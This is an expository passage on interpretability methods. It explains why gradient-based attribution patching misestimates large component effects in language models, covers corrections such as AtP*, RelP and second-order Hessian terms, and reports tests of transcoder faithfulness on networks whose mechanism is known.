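An attribution graph's edges are exact only for a frozen network, but attribution patching estimates how the original model would respond to a change. Researchers can therefore check an estimate against the result of the actual intervention. These checks show that the gradient estimates are close for most attention heads but can be badly wrong for the few with the largest effects, which are the heads that circuits are built from.

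### The first term of a Taylor expansion

Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original prompt and $a+\delta$ its activation on the contrasting prompt. Let $M$ be a measure of the output, such as the logit difference between two names, written as a function of this one activation. Activation patching computes the true effect of the substitution, and attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of its Taylor expansion:

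$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta .$$

A gradient estimate takes two forward passes to get the activations on both prompts and one backward pass to get the gradient for every component. Exact patching needs a new run for each component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts each neuron at each token as a separate component, which gives 2.7 billion components for the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

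Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same estimate to connections. To patch the edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the experimenter changes what $v$ receives from $u$ and nothing else. Because the residual stream is a sum, a change of $\delta_u$ in the output of $u$ changes the input $x_v$ by the same amount, and the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta}_{u\to v} = \delta_u \cdot \nabla_{x_v} M .$$

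The same three passes score every edge. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that this took 1.6 seconds for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small. An EAP score estimates an edge's effect on the final output, whereas an edge in an attribution graph measures a contribution to the next node.

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter. They rank all components by estimated effect, then patch the top ones exactly. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, because a component ranked too low is never patched exactly, whereas exact patching exposes an overestimate with little extra compute.

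### How a gradient misses a large effect

One cause is saturation, where the softmax is flat because a head already attends strongly to one position. In the earlier softmax example, saturation made the gradient estimate $-0.59$ when the actual change was $-1.2$. Kramár and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia-12B, using a prompt about Barcelona and Spain and a contrasting one about Beijing and China. Many of the large effects that attribution patching missed came from query and key vectors, often where replacing the vector substantially changed an attention weight.

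Cancellation can also cause large errors in gradient estimates. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimated total is $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues looked for cancellation in Pythia-12B by dividing the direct effect by the total effect for three neurons whose effects were badly underestimated. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, which indicate strong cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain its error.

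Softmax redistribution is a different kind of failure. Suppose full attention to position $j$ would add $c_j$ to the output measure. The head then adds $\bar{c} = \sum_k A_k c_k$, and the derivative with respect to the attention score $s_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \bar{c}}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(c_j - \bar{c}) .$$

Suppose two positions hold the same name, each with weight 0.49 and $c = 2$, and a third has weight 0.02 and $c = 0$. The head adds 1.96, but the derivative with respect to either name's attention score is only $0.49 \times 0.04 \approx 0.02$. Blocking attention to one name moves nearly all of its weight to the other, so the head still adds 1.92. Blocking both removes the whole 1.96.

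*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair and attributes vanishing gradients at influential attention scores to it. In the example, though, the small gradient matches the small effect of blocking one position. Neither reliably predicts what happens when the two positions change together. A correction that raises the gradient here may describe the head's role more accurately while agreeing less with the results of patching one position at a time.

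### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients handle curvature by evaluating the gradient at several points between the two activations. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average over the whole path gives the exact effect, and $S$ points give an approximation:

$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \nabla M(a+t\delta)\cdot\delta\; dt \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S} \nabla M(a+t_k\delta)\cdot\delta .$$

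This holds only if one component changes while the others keep their original inputs, so each component needs its own $S$ forward and backward passes. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, $S = 10$ requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 days of GPU time per task.

EAP-IG, the version for edges, moves all the components along their paths together, so it needs only $S$ forward and backward passes, however many edges the model has. But each gradient is computed with the other components moved too. The scores therefore mix each edge's own effect with its interactions with other edges, and using more steps doesn't separate the two.

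### Recomputing attention and dropping layers

AtP\*, the method of Kramár and colleagues, makes two changes to attribution patching. Its query-key fix recomputes the softmax exactly and uses a gradient only for what follows. If $A_q$ is the vector of attention weights at destination $q$, and $A_q^{\text{patch}}$ is the vector after the patch, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta}_{QK} = \sum_q \left(A_q^{\text{patch}} - A_q\right)\cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial A_q} .$$

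The sum has one term for a query but can have many for a key, which can affect every later destination. Computing the estimates for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In the earlier softmax example, this estimate is exactly $-1.2$ because everything after the softmax is linear.

The other change, GradDrop, addresses cancellation. For each of the model's $L$ layers, it sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero and recomputes the estimate. It then averages the absolute values:

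$$\hat{c}_{GD} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|\hat{\Delta}_{\text{without } \ell}\right| .$$

In the cancellation example, if one layer carries the whole indirect effect, dropping that layer changes the estimate from 0.01 to 1.00, and the neuron moves up the ranking. GradDrop requires $L$ backward passes, or about half as many if the implementation reuses intermediate results. It also loses the sign and size of the effect, so its scores can be used as a filter but not as edge weights.

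Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than other shortcuts, such as patching random groups. In Pythia-12B, AtP\* still badly underestimated a small minority of components. The query-key fix produced most of the improvement for attention. GradDrop corrected underestimates for some neurons on single prompts but helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, since cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. Kramár and colleagues also proposed patching random subsets of the low-ranked components to put a statistical bound on the largest effect still missing. This test assumes that the effects within a subset roughly add up.

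### Changing the backward pass

Other repairs keep the cost of a single backward pass and change the rules for computing it. GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, freezes the normalization denominators, normalizes gradients and adjusts the temperature of the softmax. The temperature $T$ divides the attention scores before the softmax exponentiates them:

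$$A_j^{(T)} = \frac{e^{s_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}} .$$

A higher temperature evens out the weights. In the example with two copies of a name, using $T = 2$ in the backward pass raises the derivative for each copy from about 0.02 to 0.04. The GIM paper reports strong results at finding circuits but acknowledges that there is still no deeper theory of why each modification helps.

Relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced, replaces the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$:

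$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{RelP}} = \delta \cdot \rho .$$

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of rules for dividing a network's output among its inputs layer by layer while keeping the total the same. The rules treat parts of nonlinear steps as constants. RelP holds normalization denominators fixed, as attribution graphs do. GELU, a common activation function, multiplies its input $x$ by a number $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1, and RelP holds that number fixed too.

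The effect of the GELU rule is easiest to see at $x = -1$, where the function equals $-0.159$ and has a slope of $-0.083$. If a patch moves the input to 0, the output rises by 0.159. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.083, while RelP predicts the rise exactly because the patch ends at zero. If the patch ended at $x = 1$, the output would rise by 1.00, but RelP would predict a rise of 0.32.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with activation patching on indirect object identification (IOI), a standard task with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They used 100 prompt pairs and eight models. The table gives the correlation with activation patching for five of those models, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

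| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

The jump in correlation from 0.006 to 0.956 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large is unusual. Estimates for attention outputs improved only slightly in most models and got slightly worse in GPT-2 small, although the researchers state that RelP consistently outperforms attribution patching. They applied no special rule to attention, so they used the ordinary gradient through the softmax. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, no correlation exceeded 0.63. Correlation also does not measure scale, so estimates that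 were all half the true effect would have a correlation of 1. Such estimates would be adequate for ranking components but not for assigning weights.

In a second test, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to find circuits of SAE features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The circuits preserved about as much of the model's behaviour as those found using integrated gradients with ten steps, but RelP required only as much computation as ordinary attribution patching.

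### The second-order term

Zhang and Wang keep the gradient and add the next term of the expansion. If $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation, then the error of attribution patching is

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L_3 \lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6} .$$

The constant $L_3$ bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the straight line from $a$ to $a + \delta$. The remainder $\Phi$ therefore shrinks with the cube of the patch size, while the Hessian term shrinks only with the square. When Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ from three points on each line, the bound held for 82 percent of the head–prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95 percent in Gemma-2-2B. In the other cases, three points were too few to find the true $L_3$, so in practice the bound is only an estimate.

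The correction needs only the product $H\delta$, so the program avoids storing $H$, which would take too much memory. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $\delta$ and differentiates the result. With this Hessian-vector product (HVP), the whole estimate takes about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. In the earlier softmax example, the correction adds $-0.52$ to the gradient estimate of $-0.59$. The total is $-1.11$, and the true value is $-1.2$.

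A large patch can take the expansion outside the range where two terms are enough. Zhang and Wang then split the patch into $K$ equal steps, with a new gradient and Hessian at the start of each:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{K} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla M(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(a_k)\,\delta\right], \qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\,\delta .$$

This takes $2K$ backward passes per component and lowers the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$.

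The same quantities give a reliability score,

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|},$$

which compares the missing second-order term with the estimate itself. A score near 1 warns that the error may be as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 percent of components. It caught 89 percent of those with errors above 50 percent, but only 36 percent of the flagged components had errors that large. Zhang and Wang propose to compute the score for every component and correct only the flagged ones. But computing the numerator already gives $\delta^{\top}H\delta$, and the correction is half of that, so anyone who has computed the score can correct the estimate for free. The score is more useful for choosing which components deserve several steps or an exact patch.

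### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. For neurons, they compared the second derivative of the network's output with $f''(z)$, the second derivative of the neuron's activation function at its input $z$. The network's second derivative was 2 to 66 times larger across three model families, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimate with $\tfrac{1}{2} f''(z)\delta^2$ gave errors above 750 percent, far worse than no correction.

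This test is harder on local corrections than it needs to be. If $m(y)$ is the output measure as a function of the neuron's activation $y = f(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2 M}{dz^2} = m'(y)\, f''(z) + m''(y)\, f'(z)^2 .$$

The local contribution is $m'(y) f''(z)$, and $m'(y)$ varies in sign and size across neurons. A correction that uses only $f''(z)$ omits this factor, so it would fail even if every later step were linear.

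Another of Zhang and Wang's measurements counts against their claim for neurons. Kramár and colleagues note that replacing a neuron's value before its activation function is the same intervention as replacing it afterwards, so the two estimates differ only in whether they linearize that function. In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2 percent before the function and 4.3 percent after it. The activation function therefore seems to cause most of the error for neurons, and researchers can avoid that error by patching after the function. Zhang and Wang's claim fits attention-head outputs and the residual stream better. A head's output passes only through a matrix before it joins the stream, so any nonlinearity must come from later in the network.

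### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang tested five model families, from GPT-2 small with 124 million parameters to Gemma-2-9B. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), completing a date range with a later year, and factual recall. Attribution patching was accurate for the typical attention head. Its median error was between 4 and 8 percent in four small models, and using one Hessian-vector product (HVP) lowered this to about 1 percent.

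The effects of the most important heads were harder to estimate. The next table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One HVP | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
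| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, dates | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too costly |

Among the models with 8 billion or more parameters, the best result was on Llama-3.1-8B, where the error fell from 19.8 to 3.5 percent, a relative reduction of 82 percent. On factual recall, the same model's error fell by only 8 percent in relative terms. On the IOI task with Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error, and it took several steps to bring the error below its starting value.

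Some of the remaining errors are too large to explain easily with the theory. Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but for Pythia-410M on the IOI task, the error was 17.3 percent with ten points and 18.5 percent with 35. Either the function curves too sharply for 35 points to capture, or the estimate and the exact patch don't measure quite the same thing. The factual-recall errors may have the same problem, so they can't be treated as error from linearization alone.

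In those factual prompts, a random word replaced the third token, which is an unnatural change. When Zhang and Wang instead swapped one landmark for another, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, the correction lowered the average error over all heads by 54 percent in GPT-2 small and 59 percent in Pythia-410M.

Comparisons with the other repairs are hard to interpret. On the five most important heads, GIM did worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 settings, with errors of 54.7 and 18.1 percent for GPT-2 small on IOI. Its softmax adjustment may explain part of this, since a method that allows for redistribution should give different results from patching one head at a time. HVP also beat AtP\* on Pythia-410M, with median errors of 1.0 and 2.9 percent for attention heads. But this is weak evidence about the method that Kramár and colleagues designed, because Zhang and Wang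 wrote their own version of AtP\*, which linearizes the softmax where the original recomputes it. They also list it as needing one backward pass, although GradDrop needs several.

Better estimates also identify more of the heads with the largest true effects. For IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching found 19 of the top 20 heads, and HVP found all 20. The clearest example is head 11 in layer 4, part of the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Its true effect of 0.77 ranks seventh. Attribution patching estimated 0.17 and ranked it 27th, while HVP estimated 0.40 and ranked it 12th. On the date task in the same model, five-step correction raised the overlap with the true top five from 70 to 83 percent. The ranking of all 144 heads barely changed, so the benefit is mostly near the cutoff a researcher uses to decide which heads to include.

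### Effects that do not add up

All these corrections estimate the effect of changing one component. If an experimenter patches several at once, the second-order terms are

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i^{\top} H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{i<j} \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\,\delta_j .$$

Zhang and Wang correct for the sum on the left, which contains each component's interaction with itself. The sum on the right contains interactions between pairs of components, which matter when, as in the earlier example, two heads carry the same name and either head alone is enough. Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776 pairs of heads, and Zhang and Wang omit the pairwise terms on the grounds that circuit-finding tools rank components one at a time.

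Their fast implementation does not clearly keep this distinction. As they describe it, the program computes one Hessian-vector product for all components together and reads off each component's share. Taken literally, the share of component $i$ is $\delta_i^{\top}\sum_j H_{ij}\delta_j$, which includes its interactions with every other component. They criticize EAP-IG for the same kind of mixing. On a benchmark of circuit-finding methods, they avoided it by scoring each edge in isolation, and the five-step version beat EAP and EAP-IG in five of six settings.

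The correction is largely untested on sparse features. An SAE's encoder adds its own nonlinearity, and Zhang and Wang leave its curvature to future work. They did try the correction on about 2,500 SAE features in each of two layers of GPT-2 small. It removed 81 to 86 percent of the error, but attribution patching already had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the true effects, so there was little to fix. This supports using attribution patching to rank single features by their effect on the output. The test didn't cover edges between features, where the estimate has to pass through a later encoder and its threshold.

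### A report from practice

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, close nested parentheses in lines of code such as "print(str(str(454". In a preliminary trial, EAP and similar shortcuts did not produce circuits with reasonable behavioural faithfulness, though the paper gives no scores for these circuits. Rai and colleagues switched to exact activation patching. To limit the computation, they searched only over attention heads and left every MLP layer in the circuit.

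Linearization may not be the only reason that EAP failed. Even with exact effects, the circuits needed very different numbers of heads to reach a faithfulness of 0.9, counting a head separately at each token. CodeLlama-7b needed 5 for three closing parentheses, while GPT-2 XL needed 8,179 for two. Ranking components by their exact individual effects can still give a very large circuit if the components interact or the behaviour is spread over many of them.

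Agreement with activation patching therefore shows that an estimate has the right value for one substitution between two chosen prompts, but not that the components with the largest values make up the mechanism. Rai and colleagues compared the patching ranking with one that scores heads by how reliably their outputs favour the right number of parentheses. In Pythia-6.9b, they took non-overlapping sets of four heads from the two rankings, and amplifying either set brought accuracy to about 100 percent. In GPT-2 medium, amplifying the ten most reliable heads had the same result, but adding five heads from the patching circuit, at positions before the final token, cut accuracy to 4 percent. Exact patching had ranked those five heads as important, but the ranking didn't show what they did or how the model would respond to a different change.

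## Experiments on networks whose mechanism is known

A researcher can check a gradient estimate by running the exact intervention and comparing the two numbers. Checking a transcoder is harder, because nobody knows which intermediate steps a language model takes. Several groups have therefore built networks whose steps they know, either by setting the weights by hand or by training the networks to follow a given program. If a transcoder reproduces such a network's outputs using steps that the network doesn't contain, the transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful, and the researcher can see exactly where it went wrong.

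### A feature for one repeated input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a one-layer network that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It has two ReLU neurons for each number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each $x_i$ is either zero or a random number between $-1$ and 1. A transcoder trained on this network with the tanh sparsity penalty finds almost exactly the right features, one for the positive half and one for the negative half of each coordinate.

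Olah then changed the data and left the network alone. In 5 percent of the examples, the input was the same point $p$, which is 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 in all the others. The network treats $p$ like any other input, but the transcoder learned an extra feature that contributes

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b).$$

This "datapoint feature" switches on for $p$ and outputs $p$. The ordinary features for the first three coordinates also rotated so that they stay off at $p$.

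The sparsity penalty explains the change, because the correct solution needs three active features to handle $p$ and the datapoint feature can handle it alone. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for instance, the ReLU's input at $p$ is $3 - 2 = 1$, so the output is exactly $p$, with zero reconstruction error. If the first coordinate is lowered from 1 to 0.9, the network returns 0.9, 1 and 1, but the datapoint feature returns 0.9 three times. An attribution graph for $p$ would trace each output to all three inputs equally, although the network computes each output from one input.

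Olah gives two necessary conditions for this kind of error: a data point must recur in the transcoder's training set, and the training must reward sparse activations. When he varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity reward, their product determined whether datapoint features appeared. Transcoders for language models plausibly meet both conditions, since web text is full of licences and other boilerplate. But the language models probably memorize some of that text too, and a feature for memorized text would be correct. Finding a datapoint feature in a real transcoder therefore doesn't prove that the transcoder is unfaithful.

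### Matching the Jacobian

The datapoint feature gives the right output at $p$ but the wrong slopes, as its Jacobian shows. For the first three coordinates at $p$, the network's Jacobian is the identity matrix, because each output depends on only one input. With the numbers above, the datapoint feature's Jacobian is a matrix of ones, so the squared difference between the two Jacobians is 6.

Olah proposes adding this difference to the transcoder's training loss. Computing whole Jacobians would be very expensive, so he multiplies both by a random vector $v$ and uses

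$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2 = K\,\mathbb{E}_v \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $K$ is a constant that depends on the scale of $v$. On the absolute-value network, this Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, though the ordinary features for the three repeated coordinates stayed slightly rotated.

A transcoder can satisfy this objective in an unintended way, by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. Such a feature is barely active, so it adds little to a penalty on activation size, but it still contributes a large slope. Researchers who study adversarial attacks call this gradient masking. The tanh penalty helps because it penalizes weakly and strongly active features more equally.

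Superposition may make the network's own Jacobian a flawed target for a transcoder to match. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for the active feature and nine small ones for whatever else those neurons represent. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would also have to model the nine small components.

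The number of active features also limits how closely a transcoder's Jacobian can match the MLP's. If 50 features are active on an input, the transcoder's Jacobian has rank at most 50, while the Jacobian of an MLP with thousands of neurons can have a much higher rank. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which measures the alignment of Jacobians in Gemma models, therefore uses the closest approximation to the MLP's Jacobian under this rank limit as the benchmark for a maximally faithful transcoder. In many layers, fewer than ten neurons or features aligned with the normalization weights dominate the similarity score unless the experimenter divides those weights out.

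Olah describes his results as very preliminary. He also notes that a transcoder can differ only so much from the layer's real mechanism, because it has to produce the layer's true output after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that must have identical memory after every operation are probably the same program. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is less constrained, because a feature that reads from the first layer can write directly to the output of a much later one.

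### Two steps reported as one

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested what a CLT does with this freedom. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is $+1$ or $-1$ and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer computes

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

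If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same goes for $g$ and $h$ with the other pair. The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

So $i$ is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. All nine values have separate directions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

The researchers trained per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer. Both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. In the second-layer PLT, the encoder read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and features activated only when the answer was true, as in the network. Under enough sparsity pressure, the CLT never activated a second-layer feature and instead used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of these each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both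 the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and canceled the matching outputs.

Intervening on $e$ shows the difference. When $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, the answer is 1. If we set $e$ to zero between the two layers, the second layer computes $\text{ReLU}(0+0+1+0-1) = 0$, but the CLT's answer stays at 1 because a first-layer feature has already written it.

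The training loss favours this shortcut. The penalty on each active feature depends on the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes to $N$ layers with vectors of equal length, the concatenated vector is only $\sqrt{N}$ times as long as one of them, while $N$ separate features would incur $N$ times the penalty of one. The tanh reduces the added penalty for extra decoders further. Suppose a feature with one decoder vector has a penalty of $\tanh(2) \approx 0.964$. A second vector of the same length raises this to $\tanh(2\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.993$, whereas a new feature of equal strength in the second layer would add another 0.964. In CLTs that limit the number of active features directly, extra decoders add no penalty.

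Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each layer's decoder separately, so that writing to $N$ layers incurs $N$ times the penalty. They had not tried this, but one commenter on the study had done so while training CLTs for Qwen 3, and found that it made little difference to how the active features were spread over the layers.

Other commenters questioned whether the toy result matters. One asked for inputs other than $\pm 1$ on which the CLT and the network disagree, since he took faithfulness to be about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers liked the proposed experiment but replied that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs, because two different methods can give the same answer on every input. The commenter answered that he only cares about unfaithfulness that leads to wrong predictions.

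The Boolean network shows that testing on new inputs might not expose a shortcut. Four ReLU features of the form $\text{ReLU}(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3)$, one for each choice of signs, sum to exactly $i$ on all 16 training inputs and everywhere else between $-1$ and 1. Trained features may be less tidy, but an ideal one-layer shortcut would pass any test with inputs in that range and still give the wrong answer when $e$ is set to zero. Since circuit analysis is largely used to predict the effects of interventions, this is a wrong prediction even by the commenter's standard.

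### Signs of the shortcut in language models

Lange and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in real models, where the evidence is indirect. They trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 small, using the same data and 10,000 features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers in every layer. This difference would be expected if the CLT moves later computation into early features, but also if GPT-2 finds many features early and then only strengthens them, which is the situation CLTs were designed for.

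One experiment added up the positive edge weights in Gemma-2-2B attribution graphs for several dozen prompts. Every layer contributed about equally with per-layer transcoders, while nearly everything came from features in the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Part of this difference comes from how edges are counted, because an edge from a CLT feature counts towards the layer where the feature reads, even if it writes much later. The two dictionaries also came from different projects, so they differed in training as well as architecture.

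The most specific evidence concerns the MIT software licence, which Gemma-2-2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce this word. One promotes all forms of "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The verb features also activated on 11 of 20 newly written prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts, so they are not specific to the licence. Steering the verb features negatively made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

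The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb features. Its late features connect mostly to features in the first two layers that identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. A reader would conclude from the PLT graph that the model relies mostly on general grammar, with a correction from memory, but from the CLT graph that it looks up the whole phrase.

The steering results favour the PLT graph, because they show that the verb direction affects the output on this prompt. They don't show that the rest of the PLT graph is right, and Lange and colleagues concede that the PLT may have added intermediate structure that the model lacks. One commenter thought the example showed only that the CLT was missing one middle-layer feature. The researchers replied that this was their point, since the loss encourages such omissions, and that they were working on more cases. For now, a single prompt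 can't show how common these omissions are.

The Copenhagen graphs of Ameisen and colleagues may be a second case, since the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features appears only in the PLT graph. Ameisen and colleagues consider shorter paths one of the main advantages of CLT graphs. Short paths are easier to read, and they reduce the risk that one missing feature makes everything before it untraceable. But path length can't distinguish a CLT that merges seven copies of one feature from a CLT that skips a computation. On the Boolean network, the unfaithful CLT would rate better than the PLT by this measure, because it has two steps from input to output and the PLT has three.

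Lange and colleagues propose a way to tell whether two layers strengthen the same feature or carry out a two-step computation. If the early layer writes in nearly the same direction as the later one, the layers may just be strengthening one feature. If the directions are almost orthogonal, the early layer has probably computed something that the later layer transforms. A researcher can confirm this by blocking only the signal from the early layer to the later one, which should do little harm to a feature that both layers support independently but should break a two-step computation.

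### Recovering known neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations stay on at each token. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, which is the form that sparse dictionaries assume. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. In a test where a language model describes a neuron and then uses the description to predict when it fires, these neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary transformer of equal quality and 0.5 for guessing.

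The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer and gave each the correct number of features and the correct number of active features. For each true neuron, they found the learned feature whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the neuron's vector, then averaged these similarities over all neurons.

| Measure | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized reconstruction error | 0.038 | 0.010 |
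| Similarity to the neurons' output vectors | 0.465 | 0.709 |
| Similarity to the neurons' input vectors | not applicable | 0.564 |

The transcoder did better even though the SAE had the easier task of reconstructing its own input. This ranking held when Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active features or used other sparsity rules. The result supports using transcoders for circuit analysis.

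The absolute numbers are less encouraging. The transcoder had the same architecture as the MLP, so a perfect solution existed, and it left only 1 percent of the output unexplained. Yet its features matched the true output vectors with an average similarity of only 0.709 and the input vectors with 0.564. Random vectors would score about 0.24, because the measure picks the best of 8,192 candidates. The input vectors matter a great deal for attribution because every edge into a feature is a dot product with its encoder vector. The averages may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they count rare neurons as much as common ones and a dictionary has few examples of the rare ones to learn from. Even so, a transcoder can reach a very low error on natural language without recovering the units that did the computing.

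These neurons are mostly free of superposition, so the test is easier than it would be on a normal model. To see what superposition does, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each sparse neuron was spread mainly over about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron, for example, combined body parts with expressions of time. A harder test would be to train a transcoder on the dense copy and check whether it recovers the sparse original's neurons.

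### Circuits built in by training

A researcher can know a network's neurons without knowing which of them form the circuit for a task. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with 86 small transformers, each trained to contain a chosen circuit. Most of the circuits come from Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights. Compiled transformers have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition, unlike trained transformers. *InterpBench* therefore uses them as templates for new transformers with ordinary-looking weights.

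During training, they repeatedly replaced the activation of one component with its value on another input, made the corresponding change in the template, and required the two outputs to match. An earlier version of this procedure allowed components without a counterpart in the template to influence the output. The new version also replaces the activations of those components and penalizes any resulting change in the output. On every validation example, in the 16 models used for testing, the components with a counterpart had the effects the template specified, and replacing the activations of the others did not change the output.

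This gives a list of true edges, which Gupta and colleagues used to score circuit-finding methods. Their score is the probability that a method ranks a random true edge above a random false one. The automated search by Conmy and colleagues, which tests edges with exact interventions, did best overall. Edge attribution patching (EAP) did poorly, but with integrated gradients it was statistically indistinguishable from the automated search.

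EAP probably fails here for a reason already seen in the errors of attribution patching. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect accuracy. A gradient at one point then misses an effect that gradients along a path can pick up. This supports averaging gradients, but it also means the test may be harsher on EAP than an ordinary language model would be. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their small models will fail on large ones too, but that doesn't follow if the failure comes from how they trained the models.

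The researchers suggest that the ground-truth circuits may not be entirely correct, because some components outside them affected the output when set to zero instead of patched. Zero ablation is itself unreliable, however. Each model also performs only one small algorithm, with whole heads and MLPs as its units, so the benchmark tests gradient methods but provides little evidence about transcoders.

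### Transformers with few weights

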